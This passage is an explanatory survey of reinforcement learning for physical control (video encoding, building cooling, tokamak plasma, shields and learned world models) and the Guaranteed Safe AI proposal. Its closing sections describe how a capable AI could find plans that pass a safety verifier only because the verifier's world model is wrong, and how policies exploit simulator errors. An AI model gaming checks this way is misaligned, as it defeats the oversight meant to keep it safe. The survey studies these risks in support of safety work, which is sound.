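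Each encoding choice affects the later ones. If a clip starts with a person talking and ends with a sports highlight, bits used on the first half are unavailable for the second, where fast motion needs them more. The encoder also predicts some frames from reference frames, so a poor reference frame lowers the quality of the frames that depend on it.

The encoder goes through the video twice. On the first pass it collects statistics about every frame, such as how much of it is moving. On the second pass MuZero chooses a QP for each frame in order. Before each choice, it receives these inputs:

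- the first-pass statistics for the whole video
- the QP, size and quality of every frame encoded so far
- the position and type of the next frame
- the length of the video, the target bitrate and the share of the bits already used

The hidden state has 512 numbers, and during training MuZero runs 200 simulations before each choice.

The bitrate limit was difficult to express as a reward. A common method is to subtract λ times the overshoot, the amount by which the video exceeds its target bitrate. But busy scenes are harder to fit within a target than static ones, so no single λ suits every video. Mandhane and colleagues tried adjusting λ during training, but the resulting program needed 256% more bits than libvpx for the same measured quality.

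Their alternative, *self-competition*, compares each encoding with the program's own earlier attempts at the same video and target. The program gets a single reward at the end:

reward = sign(P − P̄), if O ≤ 0 and Ō ≤ 0

reward = −sign(max(O, 0) − max(Ō, 0)), otherwise

P is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the new encoding, a measure of quality in decibels based on the average squared difference between the original and encoded pixels. Higher is better. O is the encoding's overshoot, and P̄ and Ō are running averages of P and O from earlier attempts.

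Suppose the limit is 512 kilobits per second, and earlier attempts averaged 38 decibels at 508 kilobits. A new encoding with 38.3 decibels at 510 kilobits gets +1 for staying within the limit and improving the picture. One with 40 decibels at 520 kilobits gets −1 for exceeding the limit, despite its better picture. If earlier attempts had averaged 530 kilobits, that 520-kilobit encoding would get +1 for reducing the overshoot. The program therefore learns to meet the limit first and then improve quality, without anyone choosing a λ for each video.

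The limit exists only in the reward, and the program has learned to respect it. All 256 QPs remain available for every frame, and no filter stops the program from choosing a series of low ones that exceeds the target.

Mandhane and colleagues tested the program on 3,062 five-second clips, each with nine target bitrates. They also tested an "augmented" version that is rewarded for saving bits when it cannot improve the picture.

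| Program | Bits saved at equal PSNR | Over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx's own rate control | baseline | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
| MuZero | 4.72% | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| MuZero, augmented | 6.28% | 16.10% | 2.25% | 70.12% |
| MuZero with adjusted penalty | −256.37% | 25.83% | 25.49% | 0.68% |

Both self-competing versions saved bits compared with libvpx and exceeded the target much less often, but they still exceeded it in about one encoding in five or six. That rate is acceptable for video, where a small overshoot does little harm, but not for a limit that protects people or equipment.

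The savings also depended on how the researchers measured quality. When they used VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers perceive, the augmented version saved only 1.88% and the other version 0.53%. The program had trained to improve PSNR, and much of its gain did not carry over to VMAF.

To help MuZero learn the dynamics, the researchers also added outputs that predict the quality and size of the last encoded frame, and the expected quality and bitrate of the whole video. They found these predictions crucial, probably because a single +1 or −1 after more than a hundred choices provides little information about any one choice. A person can also read these four predictions at each node of the search. The original MuZero did not provide them.

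Video encoding has an exact simulator because the encoder is a program in which MuZero can practise. Mandhane and colleagues ran the encoder on 3,000 processor cores for 15 hours and generated 400 million frames of training data from 20,000 short videos. An AlphaZero-style search could in principle have called the encoder too, but 200 simulations per choice could mean encoding up to 200 trial frames for every real one. The learned model reduced the computation needed for search rather than supplying rules that people lacked.

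Rate control has to be fast, so the finished program uses the QP to which the policy gives the highest probability, without searching. The researchers used MuZero's learned model and tree search only to train this policy.

### Cooling two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that had no simulator to practise in. A team from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane used it to run the chiller plants at two sites. These plants cool water that circulates through the buildings to cool the air. One site was a university campus, and the other contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

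A building can be simulated from physics, but each one needs its own model, which takes a lot of work to build and maintain. Owners of older buildings can rarely justify the expense, so the simulator was missing mainly because of cost. Changing conditions would also have made it harder to keep accurate, since deposits make chillers less efficient over months or years, cleaning restores their efficiency immediately, and temperature sensors drift.

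Every five minutes the program, called BCOOLER, used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It compares many possible sets of settings by predicting the consequences of each over the next 15 minutes. It is not a version of MuZero, because it has no dynamics function and builds no search tree.

First it generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy every written limit on the settings. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use for each candidate, along with 24 measurements that must stay within limits, such as a water temperature. The networks have the same design but different starting weights, so the spread of their predictions, σ, gives an estimate of uncertainty. BCOOLER keeps a candidate only if, for each limited measurement,

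predicted value + σ ≤ limit

(for an upper limit). It then chooses the remaining candidate with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and σ. In 5% of decisions it explores instead, favouring promising actions on which the networks disagree.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, and the networks predict 44.2°F for two candidates. BCOOLER accepts the one with a σ of 0.5, because its adjusted value is 44.7°F, and rejects the one with a σ of 1.0, because its adjusted value is 45.2°F. This resembles the cautious tree search that Oren and colleagues proposed but did not test, except that BCOOLER applies the idea to single decisions.

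### The limits people wrote

People gave BCOOLER 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its observations. A program can check an action before taking it, so BCOOLER never recommended one that broke a written action constraint. But observations such as the temperature 15 minutes later also depend on the weather and the building's occupants, so BCOOLER met the observation constraints only when its predictions were good enough. In the experiments, it met them about as often as the old controller did.

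Writing the constraints was difficult. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some constraints conflicted, leaving no permitted action. Others blocked good actions that the old controller had been taking safely. The engineers found these mistakes by examining cases where BCOOLER had no options and by comparing its decisions with the old controller's, then worked with Trane to relax the rules.

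BCOOLER's constraints can be edited, as the rules in AlphaZero's engine could be. The system checks them at each decision, so a changed temperature limit can take effect at the next decision without retraining. A limit on a measurement that the networks do not yet predict would require a new output and more training.

Luo and colleagues also wrote separate rules for choosing how many chillers to run, instead of leaving that decision to the networks. Chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so this choice requires looking much further ahead than 15 minutes.

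The old controller stayed in place as a backup and took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by too much or had no permitted action. Either team could also switch BCOOLER off. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had warned against explicitly relying on such a backup to keep a learning system safe.

### What the logs did not contain

Luo and colleagues began with several months of records from the old controller, which followed fixed rules and so hardly varied many of the settings. A network trained on these records could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's load while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for choosing them.

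The team found this problem by testing whether the networks responded correctly when one setting changed. In the records, for example, two chillers used more energy than one when demand was low but less when it was high. Early networks predicted no difference. The researchers built dozens of these tests and selected the inputs for each prediction by hand, which improved the results. They sometimes accepted a higher average prediction error to get a better estimate of the settings' effects.

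Some effects were still missing, including how the number of condenser pumps changed energy use. The team eventually trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own decisions, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. Grimm and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their theory, with actions that a policy never takes.

### The measured savings

The researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old controllers for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site. The old controllers had been tuned before the tests, so the savings might be larger at a typical plant.

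BCOOLER saved more energy in cool weather and when demand was low. It also learned to compensate for inaccurate sensors. In one case a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which had a limit of 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor then read 45°F. This opportunity would not have existed in a simulator that assumed accurate sensors. But BCOOLER relies entirely on its measurements, so if the main sensor had been faulty instead, the same behaviour could have made the water too warm without breaking the written limit.

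These are good results from live equipment, but they cover only two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues say BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one used there. The team had no time to test each part of BCOOLER separately, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from the networks rather than the human-supplied rules and input choices.

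Larger savings are easier to find in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reported a 22% improvement for a data centre simulated in EnergyPlus. The two results are not directly comparable, because the plants and the existing controllers differed. A simulated test also misses faults that the simulator doesn't model, such as some kinds of sensor drift.

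### Plasma control with known physics

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so a controller must constantly adjust the voltages of the magnetic coils. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to do this for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network controls 19 coils and updates their voltages 10,000 times a second.

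The laws that govern the plasma's shape are well known, so people could write a simulator. It treats the coils and the metal vessel as electrical circuits, and at each moment it calculates a plasma shape in which the magnetic force balances the pressure inside the plasma. A simpler equation describes the total current. The designers wrote a reward for each target shape and used a model-free method to train the network on the simulator's output.

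The plasma simulator is a deliberate compromise between accuracy and speed. It describes pressure and current in the plasma with simple curves that depend on a few adjustable numbers, including the plasma's pressure, rather than calculating how heating moves them through the plasma. The plasma's electrical resistance is also an adjustable number. The model of the power supplies is approximate too. The real ones can get stuck at zero output when the current in a coil changes direction.

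To deal with these gaps, Degrave and colleagues drew new values for the uncertain parameters at the start of each training run, from ranges based on past experiments. They did not reveal the values to the network, so it had to learn behaviour that worked across the whole range. They also added noise and delays to match the real sensors. Where they knew the simulator was unreliable, they penalised the network or ended the run so that it learned to stay away. A similar penalty kept the coil currents away from zero. Steering the network away from problem regions works only if people know where the simulator is wrong.

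The trained network then controlled the real plasma without any further adjustment. In the first main test, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 centimetres, within the 2 centimetres the researchers considered reasonable. The network also held a plasma that received extra heating, with an error of 1.4 centimetres, although the simulator did not model the heating itself. In another experiment, it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

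### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

In a 2023 follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues measured the difference between the simulator and the machine more directly. They compared three networks on holding a simple plasma shape.

| Network | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
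| Retrained with updated software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Trained with a reward for greater accuracy | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The network with the smallest error in simulation did not have the smallest error on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance in that experiment was close to the edge of the range used in training. Each figure for TCV comes from one experiment, so the difference between the last two networks could be partly due to chance. But all three made larger errors on the machine than in simulation, and the researchers conclude that reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit for this task.

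They also tried the harder task of bringing together two points where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma is zero. The typical error in the points' positions was 0.27 centimetres in simulation and 1.74 centimetres on the machine, the latter still less than half that of an earlier experiment. The plasma's vertical oscillations grew until the network lost control, 0.58 seconds after taking over.

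The networks also adapted poorly to large changes in their goals. Tracey and colleagues took a network that scored 98.5 out of 100 in simulation and moved the plasma's target position without retraining it. Its score fell to 97.3 when the target moved 2 centimetres and to 33.5 when it moved 20. A planner could search for a new solution when the target changes, but it would have to work within the 50 microseconds that TCV allows for each decision.

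Other groups have continued to use simulators for this work. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies a similar method to another tokamak and trains in a different physics simulator, NSFsim. Researchers are also learning models of plasma from experiments, as Wang, Pau and colleagues did for the shutdown phase in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025).

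### The simulator's return during training

MuZero needs an enormous number of trials to train. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game and 400 million for video compression, and in both cases a program could supply them quickly.

The table shows roughly how long the same 400 million decisions would take in each of the three domains. Mandhane and colleagues reported the video figure. The others follow from the speeds given by Luo and colleagues and Tracey and colleagues, assuming 5,000 copies of the plasma simulator run at once, as in the 2022 work.

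| Source of the trials | Time per decision | Time for 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Video encoder on 3,000 cores | varies | 15 hours |
| One real chiller plant | 5 minutes | about 3,800 years |
| One plasma simulator | about 2 seconds | about 25 years |
| 5,000 plasma simulators | about 2 seconds each | about 2 days |
| The real TCV tokamak | 0.0001 seconds | 20,000 to 40,000 experiments |

The tokamak is faster than its simulator, but each experiment lasts only one or two seconds, and an untrained network would lose control of the plasma in most of them. A simulator can also start in the middle of an experiment, which the machine cannot. Tracey and colleagues started some training runs this way so that the network could practise a difficult later stage without first completing the earlier ones. This cut the time to learn one task from about 40 hours to 10.

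More efficient learning narrows the gap. EfficientZero learned Atari games from 100,000 interactions, which a chiller plant would take just under a year to produce. That is no longer an unreasonable training time, but the facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within a few weeks. A plant's conditions also change with the seasons while a program is learning, unlike those of an Atari game.

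BCOOLER managed with about 10,000 examples a month because its networks had a much smaller task. They predicted 15 minutes ahead, and people supplied the constraints, chose the inputs and wrote the rules for the number of chillers. This human knowledge made up for the lack of simulated trials.

A learned model can replace a simulator in the search, but the training data still has to come from a simulator or from records of past behaviour, unless the real system is fast, cheap and safe to experiment on. MuZero can therefore be applied to a domain without a simulator only if such records exist or the real system meets those conditions.

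### Learning from recorded data

Many industrial systems have years of records. MuZero Unplugged can learn from these records alone, but it cannot test an action that they do not contain. Its search may consider such an action, but the learned model predicts the result, and no new experience corrects a wrong prediction.

Judging a new policy before using it is also hard. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe one method, *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. If the old controller chose an action 1% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time, each recorded example counts 50 times. The estimate then depends on a few examples, and the weights multiply over consecutive decisions. The method can't reweight actions that the old controller never took, which are most actions for a controller with fixed rules,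 such as the one in the chiller plants.

Logs from a well-run system contain especially few examples of danger. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in logs, and operators often take the constraints for granted and never write them down. The logs may therefore give a model no examples of what happens when a limit is exceeded.

Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's database of past experiments to improve their networks, but doubted that it was varied enough, because different combinations of coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape. There was little or no data for new shapes, and collecting more would have required a controller that could already produce those shapes. Their simulator could calculate these cases from the equations.

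Recorded data is more useful when the people or programs that produced it tried many different things. One way to get such data is to start with a cautious policy learned from the old records, let it run, and retrain it on the results. BCOOLER did this every day. But the program then experiments on the real system, so the limits on its actions have to work before its model is good.

### Simulators learned from video

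A more recent approach is to learn the simulator from recordings, then train a program inside it. SimPLe did this for Atari games in 2019, but its simulated games soon became inaccurate. Newer systems use far larger networks and much more video.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then trained a policy entirely inside that model. In the real game, the policy sometimes mined diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was the first program to do so without practising in the game. Its success rate was 0.7%, compared with 29% for making an iron pickaxe, an earlier step.

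This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a program like MuZero needs a simulator for training. But human players had already produced varied and skilful recordings, and a chiller plant run by fixed rules doesn't produce data like that. The model's memory also covers only about ten seconds of play, and it can get the player's inventory wrong, whereas a rules engine would keep an exact count.

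Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in 2025, generates interactive scenes from a text description at 24 frames a second. According to DeepMind, a scene stays consistent for a few minutes, and the model retains details for up to about a minute. DeepMind also reports that programs can take only a limited range of actions in a scene, that several independent characters are hard to simulate together, and that the model cannot reproduce real places accurately. These limits are serious for a simulator of industrial equipment, in which a particular valve must behave like the real one for hours.

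In 2026, the self-driving company Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3. It generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Waymo wants to use it to simulate events that its cars rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado. Practice in these events could be valuable, but their simulations are the hardest to check because there are few real recordings to compare them with.

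In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a video model as a simulator to predict what would happen when a two-armed robot followed different policies. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials and found that the model could predict which policies would do better than others, although it had more trouble with contact between the robot and small objects. Such a ranking helps engineers decide which policy to try first, but it does not show that the chosen policy will stay within a safety limit.

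Training a policy inside a learned simulator is riskier than using the simulator to compare finished policies. Tracey and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to overfit to imperfect simulators, so a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. The tokamak researchers could keep their policy away from some of those errors because they knew which physics they had left out. The makers of a simulator learned from video don't have a list of what it leaves out, so they have to find its errors by testing it against the real system.

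## Blocking forbidden actions with a written or a learned model

BCOOLER, the controller for cooling plants, kept its own settings within every written limit but could only predict whether water temperatures would stay within their limits. *Shielding* strictly checks the consequences of actions as well as the actions themselves. A program called a shield sits between the learning system and its environment and blocks any action after which breaking a rule could become unavoidable.

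Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from a rule and an *abstraction*, both written by people. The rule is in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction is a simplified model that gives the possible outcomes of each action. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule.

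### A tank that must neither overflow nor run dry

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A program opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy. Nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, so the program has to learn it. People do know that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second. The program must keep the level above 0 and below 100 litres, and it must keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

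The three-second requirement forces the shield to look ahead. It assumes the worst inflow and outflow that the abstraction allows.

| Level | Proposed change | Worst level after three seconds | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 litres | Open the valve | 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 | Allows it |
| 94 litres | Open the valve | 94 + 3 × 2 = 100 | Blocks it |
| 4 litres | Close the valve | 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 | Allows it |
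| 3 litres | Close the valve | 3 − 3 × 1 = 0 | Blocks it |

The shield also has to close a valve that has been open for a while. At 98 litres, one more second could add 2 litres, so the shield only allows the valve to be closed. Between these limits the program can do whatever saves the most energy.

To find the limits, a computer treats the problem as a game. In each round an opponent picks any outcome that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The computer starts with all the states in which the rule holds, deletes those from which the opponent could force play out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region W. The shield then allows these actions:

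allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is in W }

Here g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation, and δ gives the next state. The tank's game has 602 states, and computing its shield took less than a second.

Every state in W has at least one action that keeps the system in W, so the shield always has an action to allow. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

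The shield can give the program a list of safe actions to choose from, much as AlphaZero's legal-move mask does, though the mask removes only moves that are illegal in the current position. Alternatively, the shield can check the action the program chooses and, if it is unsafe, replace it with a safe one. A program trained with this second kind of shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

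### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process, which means that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action.
- People have written an abstraction that covers everything the environment can do.
- The learning program can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. This helps the program learn a good policy and has no effect on safety.

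The guarantee also depends on correct observations, a starting state inside W, and a rule that describes the harm people want to prevent. It does not depend on the learning program, so it holds even if that program's parameters are random.

The abstraction can be imprecise, but it must include everything the environment can do. If someone fits a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres a second, the shield still allows the valve to open when the tank holds 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank has overflowed. The shield only has to work in environments that match its abstraction, so the construction counts the game as won once observations contradict the abstraction, and the shield then stops blocking anything.

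Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for a simulated car in two seconds. The shielded car never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, their shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The program broke neither rule and scored about the same as it did without a shield.

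Engineers can also edit a shield without changing the trained network. For example, they can change the tank's minimum level and recompute the shield in about a second. The owner of the robot that broke a vase could write a model of the rooms, the doors and the vase's position without simulating the whole house. If the robot's sensors detected the vase's position, a shield built on this model would protect the vase even after someone moved it.

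Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this need is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

### A shield that imagines the future

Searching ahead in a simulator avoids the need to write an abstraction. An earlier method for Atari games, Bounded Prescience Shielding, did this by trying every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. Searching even five steps ahead required a lot of computation, and the method still needed a simulator.

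Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the simulator with a learned model. People still write the rule as a logical formula, such as "no collision, and stop if the light is red", and supply labels for collisions and red lights during training. The model is DreamerV3 with an extra output that predicts the penalty for breaking the rule.

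Two policies share control. The task policy tries to earn reward, and the backup policy tries only to avoid violations. Before each real action, the shield uses the learned model to imagine m futures in which the task policy stays in charge. It allows the proposed action if

safe futures / m ≥ 1 − Δ + ε

and otherwise hands control to the backup policy. Δ is the acceptable probability of a violation, and ε is a margin for errors in the estimate. In the experiments m was 512, Δ was 0.1 and ε was 0.09, so at least 99% of the futures had to be safe. The shield therefore allows an action with five unsafe futures out of 512 and overrides it with six.

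Each imagined future runs for 15 steps because the model's errors accumulate over longer ones. To cover 30 steps, the shield adds a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the cost incurred after the imagined future ends.

### Where certainty becomes an estimate

The tank's shield considers every outcome that its abstraction allows. The learned shield considers a sample of outcomes that its model thinks likely, so Goodall and Belardinelli can offer only a probabilistic guarantee. If the futures came from the true dynamics, the estimated probability of staying safe would be within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

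m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

When the futures come from a learned model, the requirement becomes

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

and the model must also be accurate. In every state, the probability it gives to any event at the next step must be within ε/n of the true probability, where n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead.

With 512 futures and an ε of 0.09, the first formula gives a δ of about 0.0005. The second gives about 0.25, so the estimate could be off by more than 0.09 in up to a quarter of cases. Using four times as many futures would bring δ back to about 0.0005. The accuracy condition is harder to meet, because for 30 steps every probability must be correct to within 0.003.

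Even when all this holds, the shield accepts a state with up to a 10% chance of a violation in the next 30 steps. When it intervenes, the agent is safe only if the backup policy has learned to avoid the danger.

Goodall and Belardinelli concede that the accuracy condition is strong and suggest that it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety. They also calculate how much experience would ensure it in a small environment, where a model can count what followed each action. With four actions and four possible next states, accuracy to within 0.003 with 95% confidence would take about 11 million trials of each action in each state. The bound covers only actions that the policy chooses reasonably often, so it doesn't apply to unfamiliar behaviour, where MuZero's model also did worst.

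DreamerV3 works from screen images, for which no such calculation is available. Its training reduces the gap between the model and the game "in the hope that we may use the results stated earlier", as Goodall and Belardinelli write.

### Violations in five Atari games

Each program trained for 10 million interactions with the game, and all violations during training were counted. The comparison includes a version of DreamerV3 that has no shield but subtracts an adjustable penalty for violations.

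| Game | Rule | DreamerV3 | With penalty | With learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Don't get hit or overheat | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | Stay in bounds, clear the ball before shooting | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | Don't crash | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Don't lose energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | Surface only with a diver, don't get hit or run out of oxygen | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

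The learned shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with plain DreamerV3, and the best scores stayed about the same or rose. These reductions are useful, but each program ran only once per game. In Enduro, the model-free program Rainbow had 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded program.

Seaquest allows a rough comparison between the learned shield and a written one. Alshiekh and colleagues reported that their written shield allowed no violations of its two rules, while the learned shield allowed about 40,000. Much of the difference comes from the setting, because the learned shield's rule also forbade getting hit, which is harder to foresee than running out of oxygen, and the written shield read the submarine's oxygen and depth directly from the simulator. The learned shield also had to be trained from scratch, so it offered little protection early in training.

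A year later, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, applied the method to simulated robots with continuous controls. In this setting, the two policies could conflict. When a goal lay behind a hazard, the task policy drove towards it, the backup policy braked, and the task policy drove forward again. Penalising the task policy for heading into danger made training more stable. With this change, the method produced far fewer violations than other safety-aware programs.

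### SafeDreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, put the rule into the planning itself. Their program also builds on DreamerV3 and predicts a cost alongside the reward. One version imagines 500 sequences of 15 actions and estimates what each would cost over a whole episode:

episode cost = (imagined cost / 15) × length of the episode

The planner keeps the action sequences whose cost is below a limit and favours those with the highest reward. If too few qualify, it favours those with the lowest cost instead. After refining the sequences six times, it carries out the first action of one of them and plans again.

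Huang and colleagues aimed to avoid violations altogether, but they set the cost limit at 2 for tasks that use camera images. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and each collision costs 1. A sequence with one predicted collision has an estimated cost of about 67, so the planner rejects it. But if the network predicts a cost of 0.002 per step when there is no danger, the estimate is 2. With a limit of zero, errors this small would make the planner reject every sequence, including standing still.

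For tasks with simpler sensor readings, the researchers had the model predict the next readings and calculated the cost from those predictions. A limit of zero then worked. This should also make the rule easier to edit, because a person could change the calculation without retraining the model, as long as the predicted readings included the information needed for the new rule.

A second version trains a policy inside the learned model instead of planning when it acts. During training, it applies a penalty that grows while costs exceed the limit. On five navigation and pushing tasks with simulated robots, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier program with a learned model, with 94.3% lower costs.

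| Driving task | Program | Reward | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, avoid skidding | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing, avoid skidding | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne, avoid barriers | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne, avoid barriers | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

In a third driving simulator, MetaDrive, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average cost of 2.2 per trip, where each step in a collision or off the road added 1. The results that the researchers describe as "nearly zero cost" can therefore still include a couple of violations on every drive. These figures are for programs that had already been trained, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training each task from the beginning requires substantial resources.

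The size of the hidden state and the loss term that trains the model to reconstruct its observations both strongly affected how much SafeDreamer could reduce safety violations. This is good evidence that preserving more of the observation improves safety. Unlike the robot with the vase, SafeDreamer also had a direct training signal for the hazards.

### Shields in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to make written and learned models easier to obtain or to trust. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) learns a driving model from recorded data and uses it to simulate journeys, estimating safety at each step. This avoids dangerous practice on the road, but the estimates depend on how many dangerous situations the recordings contain.

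*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. *RECREG* (2026) extends recovery-based shielding to *regular* safety properties, which a simple state machine can monitor. The tank's three-second valve requirement is one such property, and checking it requires memory of earlier steps.

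*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that still uses a written model but generates it automatically. The toolkit translates a small grid world into a model that people can read, then computes a shield from it before training. In one test the agent crosses a slippery floor beside lava, and in another it has to escape a pursuer. The user sets the level of risk and does not have to write or inspect the model. This works because the grid world is itself a program with exact rules, whereas a chiller plant has no such program to translate.

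### The proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar methods for much more powerful systems. Their approach combines a *world model*, which describes how an AI system's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the tank, the world model would be the abstraction, the safety specification would be the temporal-logic rule, and the verifier would be the calculation that finds W.

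They argue that above certain levels of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety to at least the standard that society demands of critical infrastructure. The strength of such a demonstration depends on where the world model comes from, and the paper ranks the options:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None is stated |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot read |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models, which people can partly test against known science |
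| 3 | Causal models that human experts can audit completely, perhaps written with the help of machine learning |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
| 5 | None is needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

DreamerV3 is at level 1, even when it runs inside a shield. The tank's abstraction comes closest to level 3 because it is simple enough for an engineer to audit. A learned model could also contribute at level 3 if it helped people write an auditable model instead of serving as the model itself.

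### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched in 2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The original plan was to show that AI could control physical systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that would check its outputs against a world model and a specification.

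The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected, so specialised training for the project no longer seemed worth funding. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that training into tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects will finish.

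Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will now focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall protecting connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

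The change means the programme will provide less evidence than planned about whether auditable world models can work for complicated physical systems, though none of the stated reasons for it is a technical failure of such models.

### Proofs about a model

Critics doubt that a written or learned model can block forbidden actions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, answers two critiques in particular. One is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and the other is an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

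A proof of safety covers a real system only if the model it relies on is accurate. The tank's shield was correct by construction, but the tank still overflowed after someone changed the pump. Checking the proof would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was in the model's description of the pump. Capable AI systems could make this worse. A system that searches for plans a verifier will accept may find one that passes only because the model is wrong, just as a policy can exploit an imperfect simulator.

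The difficulty is greatest for biology and human behaviour. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, a verifier would need a model of the human body that is reliable for untested substances. To prove that an AI system won't manipulate anyone, the verifier would need a definition of manipulation and a model of how people respond to whatever the system might write. Scientists have none of these, and a trained simulator of human behaviour would be the kind of unreadable model that the proposal is meant to avoid.

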